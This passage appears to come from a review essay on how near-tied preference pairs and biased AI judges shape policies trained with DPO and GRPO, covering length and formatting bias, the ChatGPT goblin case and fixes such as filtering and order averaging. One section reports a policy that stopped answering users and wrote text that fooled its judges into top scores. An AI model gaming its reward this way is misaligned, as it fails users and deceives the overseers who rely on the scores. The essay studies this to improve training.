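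Chen and colleagues had a model write 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence, then scored them against a human translation using BLEURT, an automatic metric. For each sentence, the translations with the highest and lowest scores formed a clear pair. The two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one labeled the winner. The researchers then ran DPO on about 16,000 clear pairs, either alone or together with about 16,000 tied pairs.

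Adding the ties made the policy worse. Excluding one run in which translation quality collapsed, training on the clear pairs alone raised the BLEURT score from 61.6 to as much as 67.1, while training on the combined data raised it to 66.6 at most. On summaries of Reddit posts, where ties made up about 15% of the data, the best win rate against human-written summaries was 71.5% without ties and 69.5% with them. That test used only 256 summaries, so the two-point difference could be chance. However, at all six values of β that Chen and colleagues tried with both datasets, the win rate was 1 to 7 points higher without ties. On French-to-English translation, by contrast, the best scores differed by only 0.1.

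On the Chinese task at β = 0.7, including ties in training kept the policy closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 13 compared with 44 without ties. Margins on the tied pairs hardly moved during training, and those pairs' weights stayed high. Margins on clear pairs also grew far less than when the policy trained on clear pairs alone.

The braking effect of near-ties sometimes helped. At β = 0.1, the policy trained only on clear pairs (the collapsed run set aside above) learned to write translations about three times as long as the human ones. It had the highest BLEURT score of any policy, 67.7, but its score on another metric, COMET, fell from 77.9 before training to 70.2. With ties added at the same β, the translations were only 16% longer than the human ones, and COMET rose to 80.0. Clear pairs can therefore produce extreme length without near-ties. Here, adding near-ties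 with almost arbitrary winners helped fix the problem, much as randomly labelled ties did in Moya and colleagues' hotel experiment.

Leaving ties out of the training data also doesn't make a policy neutral about them. Chen and colleagues measured margins on held-out ties at β = 0.1. For the policy trained only on clear pairs, the average was close to zero but the standard deviation was 13, so the policy strongly favoured one answer in most ties, sometimes the slightly better one and sometimes the other. With ties in the training data, the standard deviation was 4.8. A policy that has never trained on near-ties must base these preferences on what it learned from clear pairs, which could include favouring a trait that happened to go along with quality in those pairs. This is one reason to doubt that filtering out near-ties would be enough to remove a bias.

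### Losses that allow a tie

Chen and colleagues also changed the loss so that a label could record a tie. One version uses a formula that the statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 for judges who can't detect small differences. An answer wins only if its lead exceeds a threshold α:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

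Chen and colleagues set α to ln 3, or about 1.1. Two equal answers then tie half the time, and each wins a quarter of the time. If the label is a tie, the push on the margin is

$$\sigma(\alpha - d) - \sigma(\alpha + d)$$

The force that a tie label exerts on the margin $d$ is zero at $d = 0$, −0.37 at $d = 1$ and +0.37 at $d = -1$, so the loss pushes the policy back towards indifference whichever answer it favours. Ordinary DPO has no such force on a single pair, because every label marks one answer as better. It can keep a margin near zero only by averaging over conflicting labels.

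With this loss, adding ties no longer made the policy worse. On the summaries at β = 0.3, the Rao-Kupper version had a win rate of 68.0%, compared with 58.6% for ordinary DPO on the same data. A second version, based on a formula by Davidson, reached 68.8%. On Chinese translation, both versions equalled the best BLEURT score from clear pairs alone, 67.1. The Rao-Kupper version did so at a KL divergence as low as 12, while DPO on clear pairs reached that score only at 29 or more. The policy kept what it had learned from the clear pairs and otherwise changed much less. On held-out ties at β = 0.1, the standard deviation of its margins was only 1.3.

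With such a loss, a judge wouldn't have to pick an arbitrary winner when it has only a slight preference. But a biased judge can also label ties wrongly. If it adds half a point to the longer answer, it will score two answers as tied when the longer one is half a point worse. Training the policy to be indifferent between them would teach it to overvalue the longer answer by half a point. The loss would remove the bias only if the tie labels came from a source without it.

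### Training on small gaps instead of large ones

Other researchers have asked which pairs to train on when the number of pairs is fixed. Most of their results favour large gaps.

Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each sample with DPO. The smaller the gap, the slower the loss fell and the lower the trained model's win rate. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, isolated the effect of the gap more cleanly. They had a model write 200 answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and built 21 datasets by pairing answers from different points in the distribution of scores. In two of these datasets, the chosen answer scored two standard deviations above the prompt's average. The rejected answer scored one standard deviation above the average in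 the narrow-gap dataset and two below it in the wide-gap dataset. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a length-controlled win rate of 34.6% when trained on the narrow gap, compared with 48.2% for the wide gap.

The chosen answers were equally good in both datasets, so the 13.6-point difference must come from the rejected ones. When Xiao and colleagues paired the top-scoring answer with one only slightly below it, the training loss stalled, as expected if the policy had no consistent difference to learn. Still, none of the 21 datasets, including those with narrow gaps, left any of the four models they tested worse than before training.

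In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared near-ties with outright errors. They used a reward model to score the answers in existing datasets and subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen one's. A large positive difference supports the label, and a large negative one contradicts it. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 pairs of each kind. The table gives the win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

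| Pairs used for training | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model strongly agrees with the label | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward model sees a near-tie | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Reward model strongly disagrees | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Random selection | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |

Training on near-ties did worse than training on a random selection of pairs on all three datasets, but much better than training on pairs with apparently wrong labels on two of them. Policies learned from the apparently wrong labels about as fast as from the apparently right ones, while the loss on near-ties levelled off at a higher value. Deng and colleagues attribute the harm from noisy labels to a kind of shrinkage, in which random errors pull a reward model's learned weights towards zero. If the labels were pure noise, zero would be the best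 fit. Random errors therefore weaken the signal, whereas a consistent bias would give the model a signal to learn.

Poor results from DPO on pairs with small gaps may also reflect a weakness of the method itself. The loss depends only on the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, so it can fall even when both probabilities fall. The lost probability then goes to answers that no one has compared. Pang and colleagues think this is most likely when the two answers are similar, because the gradients are unstable. If so, near-ties could harm a policy even with an unbiased judge.

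To avoid this, Pang and colleagues first ran DPO only on the pairs with a score gap of at least 0.5, in order from large gaps to small. They then used supervised training on the remaining 7,387 pairs, which raises the probability of the chosen answer and ignores the rejected one. The resulting Llama model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 36.7% of comparisons, or 14.4% after a correction for length. A model trained by DPO on all the pairs in random order won 16.8%, or 9.4% after the correction. Part of that gain came from the ordering. But when Pang and colleagues varied only what followed the ordered DPO stage, supervised training on the near-ties gave a higher length-corrected win rate than either dropping them or continuing with DPO.

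The chosen answers in near-ties are therefore good enough to imitate, at least in small numbers. But when Pang and colleagues raised the gap threshold to 1.5, which sent about half the dataset to supervised training, the win rate fell to 2.6%, lower than the model's before preference training.

Supervised training on the chosen answers should also pass on less of a judge's bias than DPO, though Pang and colleagues didn't test this. If 20% of a model's answers have a trait, 32% of random pairs contain one answer with the trait and one without. A judge that picks the answer with the trait in 55% of those mixed pairs will choose an answer with the trait in 21.6% of all pairs. A policy that imitates the chosen answers would then show the trait in about 21.6% of its own answers, whereas DPO at β = 0.1 would amplify the judge's preference and, at its optimum, show the trait in 65%.

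### The case for small gaps

Qi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from most of these studies. They measured each pair's gap in implicit reward, the margin $d$, using a separate model that had already been through preference training. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. On UltraFeedback, its win rate was 19.5%, compared with 17.5% when trained on a random 10% and 16.8% on the full dataset. Choosing the smallest gaps also beat random selection on the other three datasets, by 0.8 to 1.3 points. Each difference from random selection is small enough to be chance, but all four favor the small-gap pairs.

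However, these pairs were not all near-ties. Qi and colleagues ranked the pairs by signed gap, so a pair with a gap of −5 came before one with a gap of 0. The 10% they kept therefore started with the pairs where the selecting model most strongly disagreed with the label, and it may include few true near-ties. Their gradient argument covers only positive gaps, where the weight is largest near zero.

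The result is also hard to reconcile with an experiment by Deng and colleagues, who trained on the pairs with the most negative implicit gaps and got very poor policies. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was 37.0%, compared with 77.1% for near-zero gaps and 82.9% for a random selection. Qi and colleagues selected pairs with a well-trained 8-billion-parameter model, while Deng and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model trained on only 2,000 pairs. This difference may explain the contradiction, although a better model's disagreements with the labels should reveal more wrong labels, which makes the success of Qi's selection more puzzling.

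Length may account for some of it. The implicit reward is a sum over the words in an answer, so long answers can have larger gaps in either direction. The pairs that Qi and colleagues selected were about 7% longer than average. In a test on reward models, benchmark accuracy was 71.9% with randomly selected pairs, 73.0% with the longest 10% of pairs, and 75.9% with their method, so selecting by length alone gave a little over a quarter of the improvement.

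A pair can be a near-tie by one measure and clear-cut by another. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between their reward model's gaps and the implicit gaps. On Reddit summaries, pairs with implicit gaps near zero gave a better policy than pairs with large positive ones (43.0% against 30.8%), whereas the reward model's gaps had shown a strong pattern in the opposite direction. In these studies, "near-tie" means a small gap according to some model, so two studies that seem to disagree about near-ties may be training on quite different pairs.

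Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measured usefulness more directly. For each of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, they calculated the DPO gradient and checked how closely its direction matched the average gradient on a separate validation set. This measure, the pair's influence, depends on both the weight σ(−d) and the gradient's direction, so a pair with a large weight can still have low or negative influence if its gradient points in a different direction from the validation average. They divided the pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third.

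When models trained on the lowest third of pairs, training loss fell while loss on held-out pairs rose, so what they learned either didn't help on other pairs or hurt performance on them. Training on the middle third worked best. Training on the highest third greatly increased the margins on some held-out pairs but reduced them on many others. A pair's influence rose with its implicit margin (the correlation was 0.67 on the Llama model), which is evidence against choosing pairs by small margins. Zhang and colleagues also found that a pair that helps one model can harm another, so no dataset has a fixed set of near-ties that is useless or harmful for every model.

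### Random winners and biased ones

These experiments compared pairs with small gaps to pairs with large ones, using the labels the pairs already had, and judged the results mostly by overall win rates. None of them made the labels on near-ties consistently favour a trait and then checked the trained policy for that trait. The results support the sceptic's view that near-ties are a weak source of information about quality, but they are much weaker evidence on whether near-ties can teach a policy to prefer length or an assertive tone.

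Pang and colleagues trained models on 2,000 pairs whose two answers had received identical scores, which is close to the near-tie case. The Llama model's win rate fell from 10.2% to 6.3% with high-scoring pairs and to 7.6% with low-scoring pairs. A Mistral model's win rate started at 1.2% and rose slightly in both cases. DPO on exact ties can thus change a policy noticeably, in a direction that depends on the model. But because the scores were tied, the "chosen" labels had to come from something other than the judge's scores. The experiment also didn't measure which traits the policies picked up.

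In the most suggestive test, Chen and colleagues reversed the label on every tied pair of summaries and trained again with DPO. The win rate was 60.9%, compared with 58.6% for the original labels, a difference well within chance for 256 summaries. So which answer the label favoured in a near-tie had no detectable effect on overall quality.

This gives a sceptic only indirect support, because the comparison covered only win rates and could not have revealed a change in summary length. If the original labels had favoured longer summaries, the reversed ones would have favoured shorter summaries, and one policy could have learned to write longer summaries and the other shorter ones while both won equally often. The way Chen and colleagues selected the ties also made the labels on those pairs less likely to favour length. They chose the pairs with the smallest margins under a policy already trained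 on the same labels. If those labels favoured length, that policy would have learned to give longer summaries a higher reward, and a longer summary would have tied with a shorter one only when it was worse in some other way.

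## What happened to models trained against biased judges and rewards

The formulas predict that a policy will learn a consistent bias in its labels or rewards. This happened in several experiments and in at least one commercial product. The effects ranged from useless answers to an unusual tendency to mention goblins, and some cases resemble near-ties much more closely than others.

### Similar agreement, very different policies

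Liu and colleagues studied whether a judge that does well in tests also trains a good policy. Their standard of quality was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models, on about 164,000 examples of its scoring. Some of these judges gave a score straight away, while others first reasoned in writing, which they had learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, without a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Finally, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to about 1,000 new prompts.

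Most policies trained by judges that didn't reason eventually earned the top score of 9 from their own judge. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a penalty for moving away from the reference model prevented the fall.

With reasoning judges, both scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of these policies, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and was writing text that misled judges into giving high scores. Such text also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

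The judges' test results did not predict these differences. The table shows how closely five of the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 ordinary examples, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Did its policies end up scoring well with gpt-oss-120b? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, given written criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | No |
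| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | No |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Yes |

The judge with written criteria had the highest agreement of the five, but the policies trained against it still failed. Agreement on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of how training would turn out because the policies stopped writing ordinary answers, and this is the weak point of the bounded-loss argument.

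The reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 also shared a weakness, so checking one against another did not expose it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn of the same problem with human raters. If working conditions bias all the raters in the same direction, checking whether they agree won't reveal the bias.

The experiment is weak evidence about near-ties, though. An answer that ignores the user's request is far worse than one that fulfils it, so the judges were making huge errors rather than deciding close calls. Near-ties may have mattered late in training, when most answers in a group scored close to 9 and GRPO magnified the small differences between their scores, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

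The training was unusually long and had no penalty. With the judges without reasoning, a developer who had a better judge to check against could have avoided the harm by stopping at the peak. But this would not have worked with the reasoning judges, because the better judge also scored the models trained on their labels too highly.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains a much milder case, in which the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI later found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the model, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent in that personality's responses as in all others.

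The cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward tended to give higher scores to the outputs with either word.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as creature words became more common under that prompt, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. Moya and colleagues' simplified policy, which has a single weight for each trait, would behave the same way.

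The habit could also grow in a way the formula with β leaves out, because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as training data for later models. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause, and had to add an instruction against goblins to its coding product.

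Someone worried about near-ties could point out that a small preference in one reward, meant for a fortieth of responses, spread to the rest and persisted after the personality it was meant for was gone. OpenAI noticed because users complained and staff kept seeing goblins in responses, not because test results dropped. A preference for a less conspicuous trait, such as slight overconfidence, might have gone unnoticed for longer.

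A sceptic can reply that the damage was trivial. OpenAI calls a single "little goblin" harmless, even charming, and the problem was mostly that the joke became tiresome with repetition. Test results didn't fall, which is also what one would expect if the answers were otherwise as good as before.

The comparison of outputs for the same task is fairly close to a comparison of near-ties, since a goblin in a metaphor seldom makes an answer much better or worse. However, OpenAI didn't say how large the difference in reward was, how much the outputs differed in other ways, or whether a language model gave the reward. Because the reward was supposed to favour playful language, preferring the goblin may have been partly correct under the Nerdy prompt, and the mistake was that the habit spread to answers for users without that prompt.

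### Longer answers

Researchers have studied length bias for longer than they have studied goblins. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models by reinforcement learning on three kinds of preferences: human comparisons of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and computer-generated labels for conversations (RLCD).

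The policies wrote longer answers in all three cases. To see how much of the rise in reward came from length, the researchers compared the rewards of answers of similar length from before and after training. They also trained policies with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. The table gives lengths in tokens (words or parts of words) and win rates against the model before reinforcement learning.

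| Dataset | Average length before and after | Share of reward gain not explained by length | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. In all three datasets, the labels favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at between 0.55 and 0.72. We would expect this amplification if the case for harm is right.

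It's less clear that near-ties were responsible. The WebGPT reward model correctly predicted only 61.5% of held-out labels, which is consistent with a dataset full of close pairs but also with careless labelling. Singhal and colleagues did not separate close pairs from clear ones.

The length-only results weaken any argument that relies on win rates, including the sceptic's, because a reward that ignored content matched the learned one. The evaluators were a set of OpenAI models, and their preference for long answers does not fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the reference model pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers, since repetitive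 padding would have incurred a larger penalty. Whatever the reason, a good win rate did not show that the reward had captured what people wanted, which adds to the doubt about Afzali and colleagues' experiment, in which labels barely better than chance seemed to work as well as human ones.

Singhal and colleagues also tripled the penalty, raising β from 0.04 to 0.12. In the earlier bell-curve example, growth in length is proportional to 1/β, so it should have fallen to a third, but it didn't on any of the three datasets. On WebGPT it fell further, from 130 extra tokens to 20. It fell slightly on Stack, from 54 to 47, and rose slightly on RLCD, from 35 to 38. Stack answers were already close to the length limit, which may partly explain the small change there.

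Answers have continued to get longer since then. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that average output length on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. Judges can't be the only cause of this growth. Reasoning models write more partly because working through a problem in writing helps them solve it.

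GRPO can also lengthen answers when the reward is unbiased. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes evidence that the method has a built-in tendency to do this, especially for incorrect answers. In the version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues give, the formula averages an answer's contribution over its tokens, so training discourages each token of a bad answer less when the answer is longer. For example, a bad answer with a rescaled score of −1 gets a push of −0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only −0.0025 if it is 400 tokens long. An experiment on judges' length bias under GRPO would need a comparison run with an unbiased reward to separate the judge's effect from this one.

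Answers can also grow longer without other problems appearing. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 600 steps against a strong public reward model, using a light KL penalty (β = 0.02). In four runs without any correction for length, the model's factual accuracy and expressed confidence stayed where they had been before training (a length penalty made both worse). This is good evidence for the sceptic, at least for one small model and one reward model, because the optimization was strong enough to have exaggerated a preference for assertive answers.

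### Pairs that differ only in a trait

None of these cases isolates the effect of near-ties. The most direct evidence comes from *From Lists to Emojis*, by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024). They took answers that contained bold text or a list and paired each with a copy that had the formatting removed. They always labelled the formatted version as better, then added small numbers of these pairs to the training data for a reward model.

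The rest of the data consisted of UltraFeedback pairs with a score gap above 1.0. The researchers had removed every example with the formatting being studied. They tested each reward model on 200 new pairs that differed only in formatting.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model prefers the list | Reward model prefers the bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
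| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The full set of UltraFeedback pairs with large gaps had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14% is at most 100. These small numbers were enough, which fits the earlier estimate that about 400 ties would reveal even a slight bias. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, DPO learned almost nothing from the labels on about 16,000 tied translations. The winners in those ties had no obvious trait in common, while Zhang's winners always shared one. Whether near-ties teach a model anything seems to depend on how consistent their labels are.

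An actual judge, GPT-4 Turbo (now an old model), came close to always labelling the formatted answer as better. On similar pairs, it preferred the bold version 89.5% of the time and the list 75.75% of the time, counting ties as half. Some of that preference could be reasonable, because a list can be easier to read than the same words without one.

The experiment doesn't show that near-ties can overcome opposing evidence from clear-cut pairs, because none of the other pairs contained the formatting. In ordinary data, some clear-cut pairs would include a bad answer with a list, and training on these would work against a preference for lists. The percentages also measure only how often the formatted answer scored higher, not the size of the bonus that a policy could exploit.

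Zhang and colleagues used the biased reward models to choose the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, then trained policies on these pairs with DPO (β = 0.1). After training, the policies used more bold text and more lists. The increase was larger for whichever format the pairs added to the reward model's training data had favoured, although a reward model trained without any added pairs also produced some increase.

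In another test, policies picked up the formats faster when the reward model scored new answers they wrote during training. After one round on 20,000 prompts, a policy trained this way was about as biased as one trained on 60,000 prompts in a single batch, and further rounds increased the bias. Reinforcement learning also led to more bias than single-batch DPO.

These results show that, in models of 8 billion parameters, a formatting bias passed from labels on near-identical answers, through a reward model, to a policy's behaviour. They don't establish harm, since the main measurements were of how often bold text and lists appeared, and many readers like both.

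### Preferences that travel through meaningless lists

Two further experiments used text in which no answer could be better than another. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model continue lists of numbers, five times per prompt. A second copy of the model acted as the judge. The researchers calculated how much more probable each list became when they instructed the judge to love a certain animal, such as cats. They labeled the list with the largest increase as the chosen answer and the one with the smallest increase as the rejected answer.

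They then trained one policy by DPO on these labels and another on the same pairs with every label reversed. Because the texts were identical, only the direction of the labels could cause a consistent difference between the two policies. Both policies then answered 50 multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal. The policy trained on the original labels gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the reversed-label policy did on 82% of questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas, where chance would be 50%. Chen and colleagues also reversed tied labels, but they checked the effect only by win rate, which could have missed a shift like this.

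Magistrali's labelling method was far from normal practice, however. The researchers compared the judge with and without its instruction, which removed everything except the bias from the labels. When they instead asked the judge which of two lists it preferred, as a developer would, the figures were 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. The original labels had moved the policy away from the judge's animal compared with the reversed labels. A judge trained to love the animal gave mixed results.

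Repeating the process also did not amplify the effect under DPO. The difference between the original-label and reversed-label policies shrank in the second round for all three animals, so training again did not follow the formula for repeated rounds, which predicts growth. The difference did grow when the researchers used supervised training on the chosen lists.

Kim and Choi (2026) ran a similar test with GRPO in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. Two small models, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the same model with a preference for one animal, and its score was the log probability it assigned to each list. The researchers compared each run with a matching run whose judge preferred a different animal. They tested 46 combinations of model, type of list, type of judge and pair of animals, and found a clear shift in 18,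 always towards the judge's animal.

The preference accounted for only 0.4–4% of the judges' total effect on the rewards. In two combinations, Kim and Choi removed only the part of the score on which the two judges differed. The policy moved as far from its starting point as before, but the shift towards the animal disappeared. This is unusually good evidence that a small bias in a judge's scores caused a change in a policy.

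In another test on the same two combinations, Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values that kept only their order. The shift remained about the same. A judge's bias can therefore influence GRPO by changing which answer ranks higher, even if the scores differ only slightly, as they would in a group of nearly tied answers.

The effects were very small, though. A typical shift changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. How often the model named each animal changed detectably in only two combinations, by less than one percentage point in each. When the judges had a preference for rude or harsh answers rather than for an animal, the largest shifts in how the models described their own manner were about one percentage point, and some of the models' preferences moved in the opposite direction to the judge's. Kim and Choi detected no transfer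 when the judges were built on a different model family or on larger models.

That last result is reassuring about hidden preferences, since developers often use a judge built on a different model from the policy, but less so about length or tone. A preference for elephants can reach the policy through a list of numbers only if the judge and the policy happen to associate the same numbers with elephants. Any policy can learn to write longer answers from a judge that prefers them, because the length is there in the text.

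### Whether near-ties were the route

No published study appears to have taken ordinary near-tied answers, changed only their labels to favour a trait, and then measured both the trait and the quality of the trained policy. Zhang's experiment comes closest to measuring the effect on the trait. The growth in length and the spread of goblins show that policies learn biases from their rewards, but either could have come largely from comparisons that were not close.

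Even the judge that Xia and colleagues designed to be biased only on close pairs used a very loose definition of "close". It picked the first of two film reviews whenever their estimated probabilities of being positive differed by less than 50 percentage points, so a review with a 95% probability could lose to one with 50%. Their judge for summaries picked the longer of two summaries whenever they differed by more than 4.5 words, however much worse the longer one was.

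In a third task, their judge chose between replies in a dialogue, favouring whichever was more probable under its own model if the difference was large enough. Before training, the policy beat the dataset's preferred replies 52.5% of the time, according to a GPT-6 model. The rate was 53.8% after training on a mix of 80% biased labels and 20% clean ones, and 58.9% after training on clean labels alone. The bias therefore removed most of the benefit of preference training, though each figure has a margin of error of about two points. But the bias could also override clear differences in quality, so the loss can't be attributed to near-ties.

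The size of the harm is as uncertain as the route by which it occurs. Liu's policies stopped answering the question, while ChatGPT only talked too much about goblins. No experiment has yet measured where between these extremes a policy would end up if its judge were biased only on near-ties.

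## Whether the usual corrections remove the bias

The usual corrections for biased labels on near-ties are easy to apply and all help, but several leave the preference for the trait in place, and one can create a new problem. Developers can show the judge both orders of the answers, keep its fractional preferences, drop close pairs, use a judge trained to ignore length, or penalize length directly. The limits of these corrections matter because a sceptic can accept that biased labels shift a policy and still call the problem minor if it is easy to correct.

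### Averaging over both orders

Suppose a judge adds 1.0 to the score of whichever answer comes first and 0.2 to the longer one. When two answers are equally good, the longer one has a 77% chance of winning if it comes first and a 31% chance if it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 54%, close to the 55% that the length bonus alone would produce, so averaging removes the position bias but almost none of the length bias.

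Averaging a judge's scores over both answer orders can make the length bias in the labels worse if developers then record only the winner. If a judge slightly favours longer answers but favours the first answer more, judging each near-tied pair once in random order would let the longer answer win about half the time. Averaging cancels the preference for the first answer, so the longer answer always comes out slightly ahead and wins every near-tie.

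Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, found signs of this in real judges. They tested 50 open-weight models on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer is deliberately the more attractive one. The judges agreed with human labels on 48.3% of pairs when they saw one order, and on 45.6% after averaging over both orders. Mukherjee and Sitaram explain that position bias had been partly masking the length bias. But averaging improved agreement on seven of the eight benchmarks they used, and the mean rose from 57.7% to 62.5%.

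### Keeping the judge's uncertainty

Soft labels prevent the jump from 54% to 100%, which strengthens the sceptic's case, but they don't remove the bias. A reward model that fits them perfectly still gives the longer answer a bonus of 0.2, which at β = 0.05 was enough to take a trait from 20% of answers to 93%. Lee and colleagues combined soft labels with averaging over both answer orders, and their policy's summaries still grew longer, though training on human labels lengthened them nearly as much.

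Soft labels also rely on the judge being unsure when it is likely to be wrong. On LLMBar, the judges' confidence was worse than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, so soft labels would have given extra weight to some of the worst verdicts.

### Dropping close pairs

The most direct remedy for biased near-ties is to remove them. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta discarded pairs whose answers human annotators had rated as similar. The recipe that Pang and colleagues published in 2026 uses an AI judge's scores instead, and keeps only pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.5 for DPO training.

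A filter that drops near-ties using the judge's own scores relies on numbers that already contain the bias. If two answers both deserve 7.0 and the judge adds 0.8 to the longer one, the scores are 7.8 and 7.0, and the pair passes a threshold of 0.5 as a clear win. If the longer answer is truly worse by 0.8, the same bias makes the scores equal, and the filter discards a pair that could have taught the policy that longer is sometimes worse.

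To see the effect on a whole dataset, let $g$ be the true lead of the longer answer and $b$ the bonus for length. The judge reports a lead of $g + b$, and a filter with threshold $t$ keeps the pair only if

$$|g + b| \ge t$$

The filter therefore removes pairs whose true leads are centred on $-b$ rather than zero. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the longer answer's true lead is spread evenly between −2 and 2, so that the longer answer is better in half the pairs.

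| Length bonus | Filter | Wrong labels | Pairs the longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | 7.5% | 57.5% |
| 0.3 | Gap of at least 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.8 | None | 20% | 70% |
| 0.8 | Gap of at least 0.5 | 10% | 77% |

When the bonus is smaller than the threshold, the filter removes every wrong label. When the bonus is larger, more than a third of the wrong labels remain. A developer who counted only wrong labels would see an improvement in both cases, but the remaining data favour long answers more than before, because the filter removes more pairs that the shorter answer should have won than pairs that the longer answer should have won.

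Having someone who doesn't share the bias measure the gap would avoid this. The policy would still get no direct training on ties, and Chen and colleagues found that a policy trained only on clear pairs had strong preferences on held-out ties.

### Training a judge to ignore traits

If the scores are the problem, developers could fix the judge instead. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested judges on twelve biases, including length, assertiveness and flattery. To test a trait like these, they had a language model add it to the worse answer and remove it from the better one, then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

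Ordinary accuracy poorly predicted how often the changes would overturn a reward model's correct verdicts. Two models each picked the better answer on about 83% of the original pairs, but the changes overturned 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's.

Zhou and colleagues then trained judges on extra examples in which a wrong answer displayed one of the traits. They used two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one that reasons in writing before giving a verdict and one that only gives scores. Compared with training without these examples, the share of overturned verdicts fell from 20.7% to 10.8% for the reasoning judge and from 33.3% to 12.2% for the scoring judge. The extra examples mostly did little harm to scores on general tests, although the reasoning judge lost 3.7 points on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons.

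These are large improvements, but the trained judges may have acquired the opposite bias. The reasoning judge was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the pairs in which the worse answer had gained a trait. The scoring judge was right on 75.5% and 80.5%. A judge that ignored the traits should have done about equally well on both sets. In the extra training examples, a trait such as length or assertiveness always came with an error, so the judges could have learned to treat the trait as a sign of an error. Part of the rise may also be due to filtering, since Zhou and colleagues dropped altered pairs when a strong verifier model no longer favoured the better answer, which may have left easier pairs.

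On a near-tie, a judge with a reversed bias would consistently pick the shorter or more hesitant answer. The test can't detect this because the answer with the added trait was the worse one, so penalizing the trait always helped the judge choose correctly. Zhou and colleagues could have checked for a reversed bias by training a policy with their judges, but they didn't.

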